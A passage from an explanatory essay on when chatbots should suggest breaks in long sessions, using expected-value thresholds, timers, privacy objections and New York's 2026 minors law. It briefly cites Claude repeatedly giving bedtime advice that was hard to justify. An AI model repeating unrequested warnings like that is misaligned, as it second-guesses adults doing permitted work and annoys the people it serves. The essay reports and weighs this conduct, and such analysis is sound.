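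The threshold for acting on a guess is lower for a milder response, such as asking, "What time is it for you, and how long have you been at this?" Suppose an unnecessary question does 0.25 units of harm and a well-aimed one does 2 units of good, since some users will stop once they think about it. The threshold is then 0.25/(0.25 + 2), or about 11%.

| Probability of a long sitting | Expected value of suggesting a break | Expected value of asking | Best choice |
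|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 0.9 | Suggest a break |
| 17% | −0.2 | 0.1 | Ask |
| 6% | −0.7 | −0.1 | Say nothing about it |

With these values, the chatbot should suggest a break above about 27%, ask between 11% and 27%, and just answer the user's message below 11%.

*Why Time Matters For AI* proposes an even milder response, which is to restate the chatbot's core rules to the model after a set stretch of conversation, without showing the user. This is meant to keep models from behaving worse deep into a conversation, though it wouldn't help users sleep. A false alarm would do almost no harm, so the rules could reasonably be restated in every long conversation.

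A chatbot should be surer of its guess before repeating a suggestion the user has ignored, because the repeat is less likely to help and more likely to annoy. If a right guess does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does 2 units of harm, the chatbot would need to be 67% sure. Claude's repeated bedtime advice would have been hard to justify by this standard even at night.

A clock would improve the result far more than better reading of the text would. In the earlier example of 10,000 sittings, "talking all day" appeared in 10 of the 200 long sittings and about 10 of the others. Suggesting a break whenever the phrase appears is worth 10 × 4 − 10 × 1 = 30. A timer would identify all 200 long sittings and no others, so suggesting a break in each would be worth 200 × 4 = 800.

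The timer's total of 800 assumes that everyone in a long sitting would benefit from a break, which is surely false, since some are doing a day's work and already stop for lunch. If a quarter of the 200 would benefit, the total falls to 50 × 4 − 150 × 1 = 50, and if only a tenth would, it falls to −100. The 20% threshold applies to the probability that the suggestion would help, which a clock can't establish just by showing that a sitting is long.

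Once a timer has detected a long session, the user's words can help the chatbot decide whether to suggest a break. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a break would help, or odds of 1 to 3. If "I forgot to eat" is four times as common among users who need a break as among the rest, it raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If "I'm on nights, slept till four" is a quarter as common among users who need a break as among the rest, it lowers the odds to 1 to 12, or 8%. The chatbot should suggest a break to the first user but not to the second, though both have been chatting for equally long.

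### Does it patronise adults?

An adult who is up at 3 a.m. has usually chosen to be, and may have good reasons that are none of a chatbot's business. California's time rules partly reflect this view. SB 243 requires break reminders only for known minors, and a company that checks ages can exempt adults from the new limits.

*Why Time Matters For AI* replies that the purpose is to prevent harm, and that a company neglects its duty of care if it puts engagement ahead of a user's stability. This argument is good when the user is becoming manic or delusional, but poor when the user is debugging a program. Most people in long sittings may be closer to the second case, though nobody has measured the proportions.

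Careful wording can address much of the objection. "You've been here for five hours" gives an adult a fact they may have missed and leaves the decision to them, unlike "go to bed". Letting users turn the messages off also helps. Elangovan and colleagues let participants pause their tool or change its sensitivity, and participants found it minimally disruptive.

There is also a case for having someone other than the chatbot company provide the reminder. Elangovan and colleagues point out that AI developers have an incentive to maximise engagement, which may conflict with users' welfare. A phone's operating system could count time across every chatbot app, so the reminder would also work for users who switch between them.

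### Is it a breach of privacy?

Trouble sleeping may be a symptom of depression, but a user who writes "can't sleep" while asking for a recipe hasn't asked for an assessment. A chatbot that uses the remark in its next reply does roughly what a friend would. The objection that the user didn't ask for this is much stronger if the company stores a label such as "probable insomnia", combines it with other labels or uses it to sell something.

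Clocks can also reveal private information. Months of timestamps show when someone usually sleeps, and Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more symptoms of depression do more of their chatting at night. A timer that deletes its record after each session reveals much less. Analyzing the text can also expose it to another company. By default, the tool in *Safety Nudges* sent each exchange to a model from a different company than the one running the chatbot.

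The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars chatbots from using what minors told them about their health, well-being or personal lives more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The ban also protects users whose age the operator hasn't checked.

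If a 16-year-old writes "I haven't slept" at 11 p.m., this privacy law lets the chatbot take the remark into account at midnight but not at noon the next day. Operators need to know when the user wrote the remark to apply the 12-hour rule, so the law gives them a reason to keep timestamps. It would also prevent a chatbot from using a minor's remarks to notice a third bad night in a row.

The same law bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot can probably ask "What time is it for you?", but it might not be allowed to ask "You sound exhausted, are you all right?" In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends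 and prohibited behavior begins".

### What if the user lies?

A user asked how much time has passed can say "only ten minutes" after nine hours to avoid a lecture. Asking can still be worthwhile, because the answer is evidence like any other remark.

Suppose the chatbot asks the user with a 17% chance of being in a long sitting whether they have been there for hours. If half of users in long sittings deny it and 2% of other users say yes, perhaps as a joke, an admission is 25 times as common in long sittings as in the rest. It therefore raises the probability to about 84%, while a denial lowers it only to about 9%. The chatbot should suggest a break after an admission and drop the subject after a denial, which means it will miss half of the long sittings it asks about.

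New York's new law treats statements about age in a similar way. An operator may rely on a user's statement that they are a minor, but not on a statement that they are an adult. A denial of long use deserves the same caution, since a user who has just arrived and one who is embarrassed about staying up late in the app would both write it. If the app has timestamps for the sitting, it doesn't need to ask how long the user has been there and can ask whether they have slept instead.
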